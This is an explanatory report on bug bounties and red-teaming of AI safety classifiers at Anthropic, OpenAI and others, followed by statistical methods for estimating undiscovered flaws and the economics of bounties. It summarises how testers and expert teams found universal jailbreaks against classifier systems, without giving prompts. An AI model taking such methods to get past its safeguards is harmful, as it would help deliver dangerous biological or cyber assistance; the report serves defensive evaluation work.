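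According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two of the seven days. One had a universal jailbreak. Another had a method that Anthropic considered borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last one, parts of the answer. The other two participants' methods didn't meet the definition of universal.

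Nobody beat the system in the first five days of Anthropic's week-long challenge, so Anthropic would have reported no successful attack if it had stopped then. It announced the main prizes only on the third day, when it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid $55,000 in total, including extra awards to two other participants. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* presents the result as evidence that outsiders complement a developer's own team. HackerOne ran the bounty and profits from that conclusion, but in this case outside testing did find a weakness that mattered.

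The grader made mistakes here too. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that running the grader again would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. It also re-marked the work of two people who had stopped one level short. That error rate is small, but with only four winners, a single error could change who gets the money.

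Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. The grader gave immediate feedback, and the company left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them. Both points are fair, but real attackers have no deadline and don't have to tell the company when they succeed.

### Pre-release testing and the standing programme

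The next bounty, in May 2025, again covered safeguards that Anthropic had not deployed, and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic invited testers from the first programme along with new applicants, and testing ran until 18 May. Four days later, it moved the participants to a new programme for its latest model, Claude Opus 4.

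Anthropic now runs a standing bounty on its deployed systems. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer the company's set of harmful biology questions. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Accepted testers get free use of a model with the same classifiers as the company's most advanced public model. The programme also tests whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks.

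A standing bounty suits safeguards that change often, because a result from May might not apply to a classifier retrained in June. But its testers work on safeguards that have already been released, so their findings come too late to stop the release. Anthropic says it still runs occasional targeted programmes on classifiers it hopes to launch.

Testers have to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed. Without Anthropic's permission, they can't warn other developers whose models might be vulnerable to the same method. Anthropic could solve this by sharing such reports with those developers itself.

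### A system that bounty testers could not break

In their January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems that bounty testers had attacked. The oldest used separate classifiers for requests and answers. The researchers replaced these with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request, making coded language easier to recognise. To reduce the computing power needed, they then built a two-stage cascade, in which a classifier that uses less computing power checks everything and passes about a tenth of it to a better one. The production version replaces the first classifier with a probe, a very small program that reads the guarded model's internal calculations.

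In the table below, a high-risk find is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk finds | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, at half detail | 0.073% | 100 |
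| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, at half detail | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | None, at full detail | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None, at half detail | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fourth column uses a different standard for the cascade. The researchers report only that no single method matched an unguarded model's full detail on every question. One of the five high-risk finds may still have produced answers to all eight questions at half that detail, which would have counted as universal for the other systems.

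The most important result, reported in a footnote, is that expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although it took them substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty testers had made 569,000 attempts on it without finding one. Their failure showed what those testers could do with their own methods for the money on offer, but not that the system could withstand a skilled team with better tools.

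The same doubt applies to the production version. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities found, at about one per 200,000 attempts, and the only one took 30 hours to find. But testers made only about a third as many attempts on it as on the cascade, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report any attack on it by the kind of experts who broke the cascade. With so few vulnerabilities found, the ranking of the last three systems could also be due to chance.

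The experts probably succeeded partly because of their tools. An individual hoping to win a prize has little reason to spend thousands of dollars on an automated search that may find nothing, but Britain's AISI has a program that generates universal jailbreaks automatically. A developer that wants to test its safeguards against such methods should hire a team to use them or offer bounty testers a computing budget.

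The rules also changed between campaigns, which makes the four systems harder to compare. For the last two, Anthropic replaced half the questions and gave testers the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal methods and less for narrow ones, and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. These changes encouraged testers to look for the attacks Anthropic feared most, and the researchers found that the practice questions improved the reports. The lower rewards for narrow attacks could also have been enough to make them rarer.

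### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI also asks testers to find a single method that gets the model to answer a fixed set of questions, but it has run its biology bounties mainly on products already in use.

| Announced | Product | Questions | Top reward | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 10 | $25,000 | After deployment |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | After deployment |
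| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the desktop version of its coding tool Codex | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Intended to test safeguards after deployment |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not announced | $50,000 | Standing programme, announced on the date of the model's system card |

The first two programmes rewarded speed. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. Anyone who came second could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes but also required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation. This was a sensible change, because an attack that alerts the company is less dangerous than one that goes unnoticed.

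OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and dropped the prize for using several prompts. It covered only Codex, so if no tester succeeded, that would not show that the safeguards also held in ChatGPT, where the surrounding software may differ. Testers had a generous three months, from 28 April to 27 July (VPN Central, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*, 2026).

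On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Suppose a tester values an hour at $50 and expects to need 100 hours, the time one universal jailbreak took in Anthropic's programme. The search costs $5,000, so the tester would need a 20% chance of success to break even with the old reward, but only a 10% chance with the new one. OpenAI still pays far more for the worst conventional flaws. Its separate security bounty now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

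OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from its biology bounties. Its non-disclosure terms for the 2025 and April 2026 programmes cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so the testers can't publish them. Outsiders can't tell whether nobody won, somebody won and OpenAI fixed the weakness, or hardly anybody took part. Like Anthropic, OpenAI could publish the number of active testers, their hours and their best score without revealing any prompts.

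### Bounties beside other tests in 2026

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Recent cards show why a bounty result should be read alongside other results.

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that experts who kept trying could get the model itself to give forbidden biological help. A classifier identified the serious attacks, and the final system blocked every severe jailbreak OpenAI had verified. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber question OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final result because the version it received had a configuration problem. The card contains no results from the biology bounty, which had only just started.

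OpenAI searched much harder before its next release, using more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip) to look for universal jailbreaks automatically, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the card by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

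These results show that an expert team can beat safeguards soon after the developer's own extensive search for flaws. They don't show that AISI would have beaten the biology safeguards as easily. Cyber safeguards have a harder task, because the same request can come from a criminal or from someone protecting a company's network. For its part, a bounty on biology provides almost no evidence about safeguards for cyberattacks.

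Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 comes closest to a side-by-side comparison, with separate sections on attacks by AISI, bounty hunters, Anthropic's own testers and other outside teams. Anthropic concludes from the evidence as a whole that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak.

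Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, people claimed to have jailbroken it, which Anthropic disputed, according to SecurityWeek. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that persuading a model to drop a polite refusal is different from defeating a classifier that blocks dangerous answers. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone to comply. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak.

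Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. When Anthropic restored the model, it published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from informational to critical. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities and how many tasks it works on. They also score how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily criminals could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' abilities gets the lowest level regardless of its other scores.

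A jailbreak can therefore become less serious even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at the time, so the jailbreak could have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. A developer that pays by severity could save money by responding slowly, so it should judge severity as of a fixed date, preferably the day the report arrived.

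The scale could also clarify claims based on the number of jailbreaks found. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in generative AI, wrote that it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when one made headlines. Anthropic's bounty hunters had reportedly found no universal jailbreak. Both can be true, and 11 narrow jailbreaks may help an attacker less than one that works on everything. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which is more precise than saying that nobody has broken the model.

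### Whether jailbreaks belong in bounties

Google, by contrast, excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of a model's answers from the reward programme it launched for its AI products in October 2025. It asked people to report these problems through each product's feedback button, so that its safety teams could diagnose the model's behaviour and improve its training. The programme did cover attacks that make a product take harmful actions or leak a user's data.

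There is a good argument against paying a bounty for every answer a model's developer dislikes. Anyone can get a large model to produce such an answer, so the payments would never end, and triage staff would have to judge thousands of borderline cases. Reports are most useful when together they show a pattern that the developer can correct in training, and paying for each example separately does little to reveal such patterns.

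The argument is weaker for universal jailbreaks. They are rare enough to pay for, and a fixed question set makes them fairly easy to check. The developer can also use each one to train its classifiers against similar attacks. Anthropic's bounties exposed a weakness in the classifiers and a fault in the software around them. The first programme and the public challenge cost $150,000 together.

Bounties also compete with publicity, because someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online within minutes and get brief public attention. Anthropic gives this as one reason for its standing programme, which is meant as a legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating. A reward gives an undecided finder a reason to report first, though it won't persuade everyone to stay quiet.

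A developer's own bounty also can't show whether its safeguards are better than a competitor's, because each company chooses its own questions, rubric and testers. Independent researchers can test every model under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Open contests can also cover several companies' models at once. Kahn (2026) reports, in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that the company offered $300,000 in prizes for one in October 2026.

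A developer can combine Google's approach with Anthropic's by collecting individual bad answers through a feedback button and paying for methods that defeat a named safeguard across a fixed set of questions. When a jailbreak makes an agent send someone's files to a stranger, the developer can treat it as an ordinary security flaw, because the tester can prove the damage with a test account and nobody has to share dangerous information.

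## Estimating what remains undiscovered

Suppose two companies each run a bounty on a payment app and receive no reports of serious vulnerabilities. At the first, forty people spent an hour each on the login page. At the second, two specialists spent 200 hours each with the source code and several test accounts. Both can truthfully say that testers found nothing serious, but customers have much more reason to trust the second app.

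A developer that records testers' effort, skill and access can estimate how often a similar search might still find a flaw, and sometimes how many flaws remain. The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on assumptions that are often wrong.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers succeed at a constant average rate of *r* times per hour. The chance that they have no success in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). If *r* were high, a clean result would be very unlikely, so a clean result lets the developer rule out high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper bound:

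*e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996, which gives the rule its name. The rule works for prompts as well as hours. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still answer about 1 in 174 similar prompts harmfully.

Bounty testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version of Anthropic's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. With the total rounded to 1,700 hours, the upper bound on the success rate is 3 ÷ 1,700, or about one success per 570 hours. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. But if it were at the upper bound, a second search of 1,700 hours would have a 95% chance of success. Ten equally skilled criminals working full time could do that search in about a month.

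The number of hours is uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues estimated it in five-minute blocks from logs of testers' requests. For Anthropic's first programme, Sharma and colleagues' range of hours puts the upper bound between one success per 1,080 hours and one per 2,470.

### What the rule assumes

The calculation is valid only if all of the following hold:

- Every hour has the same chance of success, however long the tester has already worked.
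- Testers work independently and don't keep repeating the same ideas.
- Testers report every success, and the developer recognises it.
- The system stays the same during the test and afterwards.
- Future attackers have the same skill, tools and access as the testers.

The first assumption fails when an attack takes a long time to develop. One tester needed 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's exchange classifier. If 170 people spend ten hours each on a system like that, they may all give up long before anyone could succeed. Seventeen people who spend 100 hours each have a much better chance, even though both groups report the same total of 1,700 hours.

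Kaur therefore argues that when testers adapt each attempt to the last, the developer should count whole campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. If 17 testers each complete a campaign and all fail, up to 16% of similar campaigns might still succeed. In Anthropic's first programme, 183 active testers failed to find a universal jailbreak, so up to about 1.6% of similar testers, or 16 in 1,000, might still find one.

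The last assumption matters most. Suppose 17 of the 1,700 hours came from experts who succeed once every 50 hours on average, and that nobody else can succeed at all. The chance that nobody succeeds during the test is e^(−17/50), or 71%. The developer would then probably report a maximum rate of one success per 570 hours, although an expert would need only about 50 on average. The 17 expert hours alone rule out only rates above one success every six hours or so. Similarly, experts outside the bounty broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade after the bounty's testers had failed to.

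### Comparing two systems

Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk finds in 695,000 attempts on their oldest system (18.7 per million) and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier (8.8 per million). The older system's rate was about twice as high, but with only two finds on the exchange classifier, chance could easily produce such a gap.

A conditional binomial test measures how easily chance could produce this split in finds between the systems. It treats the total of 15 finds as fixed and assumes the systems are equally hard to break. Each find is then equally likely to come from any of the 921,000 attempts, so it has a 24.5% chance (226 in 921) of coming from the exchange classifier. The calculation is the same as for 15 tosses of a coin that lands heads 24.5% of the time.

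| Finds on the exchange classifier | Probability if the systems are equally hard to break |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 16.3% |
| Two or fewer | 24.9% |

The one-sided *p*-value is therefore about 0.25. If the systems were equally strong, the newer one would look at least this much better in a quarter of such comparisons. The 95% interval for the ratio of the older system's rate to the newer one's is also very wide, from 0.5 to 19. If the developer collected four times as much data and saw the same rates, *p* would fall to about 0.03.

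The production version had one high-risk find in 198,000 attempts. Comparing it with the oldest system gives a *p* of about 0.15, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The three newer systems together had eight finds in 993,000 attempts, and the same comparison gives a *p* of about 0.045. This is better evidence that the newer designs are stronger as a group, but trying several groupings after seeing the results makes it more likely that one will look convincing.

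All these *p*-values are too low because attempts are not independent. A tester who finds one trick may send thousands of variations and submit several reports based on it. Suppose the 13 finds on the oldest system came from five separate ideas, and the two on the exchange classifier came from two. If we compare ideas instead of finds, *p* rises to 0.77 and the apparent advantage disappears.

Kaur describes a standard correction for related attempts, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the average size of a group of related attempts, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 695,000 attempts provide about as much information as 204,000 independent ones.

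Statistical tests also can't fix an unfair comparison. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they accurately measure the same thing. In Anthropic's case, the oldest classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. The company's researchers believe the difference in models mattered little, but later campaigns also changed the questions and rewards. A fairer test would randomly assign testers to the two systems, with the same questions and pay, and compare how many succeed on each.

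### Estimating the total from overlap

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

Suppose the payment company's staff find 40 flaws, outsiders find 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The outsiders have found 12 of the staff's 40, or 30%. If they have also found 30% of all the flaws in the app, their 30 flaws are 30% of the total:

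*total ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100*

The two groups have found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain.

Chapman's adjusted formula, which works better with small numbers, gives 41 × 31 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 97 flaws in total. The 95% interval runs from about 65 to 129, so between 7 and 71 flaws could remain. This estimate also uses only two lists, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors.

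The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both groups find the obvious ones. These inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low, as in this example:

| | Flaws in the app | Found by staff | Found by outsiders | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Hard | 150 | 25 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 170 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The company sees only the last three figures in the bottom row and again estimates 100 flaws. There are actually 170, so 112 remain undiscovered, not the 42 the company expects. Nearly all of these are hard to find, but a patient attacker could still find some.

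When the groups have different habits, the formula overestimates the total. In the earlier example, one tester was good at permission flaws and the other at timing flaws. Each found 53 of the 100 flaws, and they had about 16 in common, so the formula would estimate a total of 176. A company can reduce both errors by making a separate estimate for each part of the product or type of flaw, but each estimate then depends on a smaller and less reliable overlap.

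### Keeping the two searches separate

Capture-recapture works only if neither group's findings influence the other's search. If an employee tells an outside tester where to look, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. If the company gives outsiders its list of known flaws, which is normally a good way to prevent duplicates, they avoid those flaws and the estimate rises. The company should keep both lists secret until both searches end and ask testers not to discuss findings with each other.

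Both groups must also search the same build, with every flaw left in place. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which code reviewers don't fix the flaws they find, to see whether a second team finds them too. The rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox can't give a good estimate of this kind because developers kept fixing flaws while people searched. The company also has to pay for duplicate reports during the measurement, or outsiders may not bother to report flaws they suspect others have found.

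Mistakes in matching reports can change the estimate substantially. If triagers fail to recognise three of the 12 shared flaws because testers described them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. Invalid reports also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to links in mathematical proof code, explains the error when one list is complete and correct. In that case, if only 80% of the entries on the other list are real, the estimate is 25% too high.

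Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, challenges the idea of a fixed total. Spring finds no reason to doubt that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice, and recommends putting more effort into fast patches and resilient systems. This is a good objection to treating the estimate as a count of every flaw in a product, but the estimate can still be useful as a rough count of the flaws that similar testers could find with similar methods. Better methods find more flaws. For example, an estimate based on the overlap between Firefox's testers in 2025 could not have been expected to include all the flaws that Mozilla found with a new AI model in 2026.

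### Planted flaws

A developer can measure how thoroughly testers search by planting flaws in the test build. Suppose the payment company plants ten and the testers find six of them, along with 30 real flaws. If the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, the testers have found about 60% of the real ones, so the app has about 50 real flaws and about 20 remain undiscovered. With only ten planted flaws, the testers' true success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which puts the total number of real flaws between 34 and 115.

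Programmers may plant flaws that are too easy to find, since subtle ones are hard to invent. The company could instead put back real flaws that it has already fixed, as long as the testers have never seen them. If the testers find none of the planted flaws, their failure to find real ones is almost no evidence that the app is sound.

Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose planting flaws mainly to attract testers. Testers who might find no real flaw have more reason to start searching if the build is certain to contain a planted one that pays a reward. In one example, with two potential testers and a small budget, a planted flaw raises the developer's expected benefit by about a quarter. In their model, one planted flaw is enough, because offering all the money for the easiest flaw attracts the most testers.

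They also suggest using planted flaws to find out how many people are taking part and how far they have got. One easy flaw can show only who has started. To measure progress, the company needs several flaws, from an obvious one on the login page to one that takes days of work to find.

Testers may suspect that a developer will call a real flaw "planted" to pay less for it. To prevent this, the developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the altered code before the test and reveal the code afterwards, so that anyone can check that the two match. Gersbach and colleagues also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which are much harder to build but would let testers confirm at the start that a planted flaw exists without learning where it is. With either method, the developer must remove every planted flaw and retest the build before release.

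The equivalent of a planted flaw for AI safeguards is what Kaur calls a positive control, a model that the developer knows has the weakness. Anthropic could secretly give some testers an older system with known universal jailbreaks. If they failed to break that system too, failure to break the new one would be only weak evidence that it is secure.

The developer also needs to know how often the same testers break strong safeguards. Suppose a team breaks weak safeguards in 90% of its campaigns and strong ones in 10%. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that the safeguards are weak to a ninth of their previous value. If the team instead breaks strong safeguards in 85% of campaigns, a failure cuts those odds only to two-thirds. Kaur reports that AI developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often testers succeed against them.

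### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzers run so many tests that researchers can estimate the chance that the next one will reveal something new. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for species, with pieces of code in place of animals. If many pieces have been reached by only one input, the fuzzer has probably not reached others at all. The Good–Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches for campaigns that find no vulnerabilities, turns this into a number:

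*chance that the next input reaches new code ≈ pieces of code reached exactly once ÷ inputs tried*

Suppose the payment company's fuzzer has tried a million inputs, and 20 pieces of code have each run only once. The next input has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching new code. A fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would therefore reach new code about once every 50 seconds, so the company should keep going. *STADS* gives an example in which the chance had fallen to about 1 in 50 million after 100 hours. At 1,000 inputs a second, that is about one discovery every 14 hours.

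The chance of reaching new code serves as an upper bound on the chance of finding a new bug, because most new code contains no bug. The bound can fail when an input triggers a bug in code the fuzzer has already reached. In the payment app, the input "9RENT" causes the fault but runs the same copying code as the harmless "4RENT".

Modern fuzzers complicate the estimate because they learn from earlier inputs, which makes a given bug more likely to turn up as the campaign continues. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The paper introduces new estimators to account for this rising probability.

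Good–Turing can also overestimate the chance of a discovery, as Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. One input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code together, and Good–Turing counts each piece separately. In their example, the 100th input enters a long, unexplored part of a program and raises the number of pieces reached by only one input from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Their estimator instead counts the inputs that reached at least one piece no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%.

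On eight real programs, the new estimator's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who used it to decide when to stop would waste about a seventh as much time as one who used Good–Turing. The new estimator is an improvement for developers who fuzz, but its estimates apply only to the way their fuzzer generates inputs. An attacker who has a better fuzzer or reads the code may find a flaw that the first fuzzer would almost never reach.

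In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the same formula to the flaws that users of a preview encounter. If users run into flaws 200 times, and 18 of the flaws appear only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves an unknown flaw is 9%. The developer needs a record of every encounter, because a list with one entry per flaw would make every flaw seem to have appeared only once.

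They call the result a conservative upper bound, but it overestimates the true figure only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common flaws and 25 encounters, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in just 53% of samples. With 100 encounters, this rose to 89%. The method also models ordinary users, who encounter rare flaws by accident. Attackers look for those flaws on purpose, so a low estimate is better evidence that the software will rarely fail in everyday use than that it is secure.

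### Estimates checked against later results

Estimates of how many flaws remain undiscovered are hard to test because nobody knows the true number. In an early study, Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs without knowing how many defects the documents contained. For fuzzing, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing estimates on artificial programs in which researchers know how much code an input can reach.

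Researchers can partly check an estimate in paid testing by making it early and comparing it with what testers find later. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), using 46,434 reports from 218 tasks on a Chinese platform. They grouped the reports in order of arrival and treated each group as another catch of fish. The table gives results for the estimator they recommend, which allows for differences between bugs and between testers.

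| Share of reports received | Median error in estimated total | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% too low | 42 percentage points |
| 25% | 11% too low | 38 percentage points |
| 50% | 4% too low | 19 percentage points |
| 75% | None | 12 percentage points |

At the 10% mark, the estimates were no better than assuming that every task had the typical number of bugs, an assumption with a median error of 26%. By the halfway mark, they were accurate enough to be useful. Closing each task once the estimate indicated that testers had found every bug would have saved a median of 30% of the cost, and testers would still have found all the bugs in the median task.

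The "true total" in this study was the number of bugs the same crowd eventually found, so bugs that everyone missed don't count against the estimates. Late estimates are also bound to look accurate because few reports remain. The study is good evidence that capture-recapture can predict when a crowd will stop finding new bugs. It doesn't show whether a more skilled group would then find more, and it covers bugs in general, not just vulnerabilities.

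Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ran a comparable test on AI models. A prompt that a model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in thousands of tries. The researchers measured the chance of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small set. They then worked out how the highest chance grew as they added prompts, and extended the trend to a much larger set.

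In misuse tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes tested, 72% did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. This is impressive for an event that may never occur in the small test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which isn't true when an attacker studies each refusal and changes tactics.

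### What a results table should report

A developer that publishes a clean result should give readers enough information to do these calculations themselves. The table below shows what to include, with Anthropic's production system as an example.

| Item | What to state | Anthropic's production system |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | The total, how the developer measured it, and how the hours were spread across testers | About 1,736, estimated from logs |
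| Tester skill | Relevant experience, past finds, and the share of hours from experts | Bounty participants, with no breakdown by skill |
| Access | Source code, tools, feedback and free use | Free use of the guarded model, plus practice questions and marking rubrics |
| Attempts | The number, what counts as one, and how many people made them | About 198,000, from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused |
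| Partial successes | The number at each level short of a full break | One method that answered more than five of the eight questions |
| Time to first success | Separate figures for partial and full success | 30 hours for the partial success; no universal jailbreak |

Partial successes are especially useful when no tester finds a universal jailbreak. If ten testers each got seven of the eight answers, a universal jailbreak would probably be close. If nobody got more than one answer, the safeguards would look much stronger.

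Reported times to success are hard to interpret because they leave out testers who gave up. The four universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's oldest system took an average of 27 hours, by the testers' own account. One person took 100 hours to find one for the exchange classifier, but others may have spent longer and found nothing. Publishing the hours of unsuccessful testers too would show how many people worked long enough to have a realistic chance of succeeding.

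The developer also has to count successes and attempts in the same unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, which reported harmful answers for four of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, so there were 1,640 answers, but the card didn't give the number of harmful ones. Readers therefore couldn't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful answer. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from leading AI developers and found only one result with exact figures for both harmful outcomes and trials.

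## Dividing effort and deciding on release

A developer should spend its next dollar on the testing that will prevent the most harm, and the best choice changes as testing goes on. In the earlier example of an app with 100 flaws, a second 20 days from the in-house tester found 13 more, while 20 days from an outsider with different habits found 37. The outsider was the better choice unless those days cost more than about 2.8 times as much as the in-house tester's. If the company had started with the outsider, the in-house tester would have been the better choice next, by the same reasoning.

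Private tests still come first, since each new flaw that survives until the bounty costs the company a reward as well as a repair.

### A model of the race to find flaws

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models the decision as a two-stage game. The developer first chooses a release date and two rewards, one for severe flaws and one for lesser ones. Each extra week of testing lowers the chance that a severe flaw remains, but by less than the week before, and a later launch earns less money. After release, honest experts and attackers race to find any remaining severe flaw, and only the first finder gains. They search harder when the prize is larger or a flaw is more likely to exist, and less hard when they have more rivals.

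If searching costs both sides the same, the best reward for a severe flaw is:

*½ × (L + W − r) − c × N × (N − 1) ÷ (2 × m × K)*

Here *L* is the developer's loss from a breach, *W* is what an attacker would gain, and *r* is the value of the credit an honest finder receives. *N* is the number of people searching, of whom *m* are attackers, and *K* is the chance that a severe flaw remains. The cost of searching rises with effort, and *c* sets how steeply.

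Suppose five honest experts and ten attackers search the payment app, which has a 30% chance of containing a severe flaw. A breach would cost the company $2 million and earn the attacker $200,000, credit is worth $10,000, and *c* is $20,000. The best reward is then $395,000. If a severe flaw exists, this reward raises the chance that an honest expert finds it first from 29% to 38%.

The company's expected profit rises by only about $11,000, because it also pays $395,000 in the cases where an unpaid expert would have won the race. If *c* were $30,000 instead, the best reward would fall to $45,000. Nobody can measure *c* precisely enough to set a price with the formula, but it does show that rewards should rise with the damage a flaw could do and that public credit can replace some of the cash.

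The $11,000 assumes that unpaid experts would have kept the flaw private until the company fixed it. If they might have published it at once, and publication cost the company a tenth as much as a breach, the bounty would be worth another $17,000. In this example, controlling disclosure is therefore worth more than winning the race more often. A free disclosure policy might secure part of that benefit.

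Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a bounty raises profit whenever the conditions for running one hold, including a best reward above zero. This result is almost automatic because their basic model leaves out the cost of running the programme. They acknowledge that with a fixed cost for lawyers, triage staff and platform fees, some developers would do better without a bounty. In the example, a few weeks of one employee's time would use up the $11,000.

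The model also assumes that someone finds every severe flaw, since the two sides' chances of being first add up to 100%. Real flaws can go unnoticed for decades, as some in Firefox did. Paying for a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents no breach, so the model probably overstates what a bounty saves.

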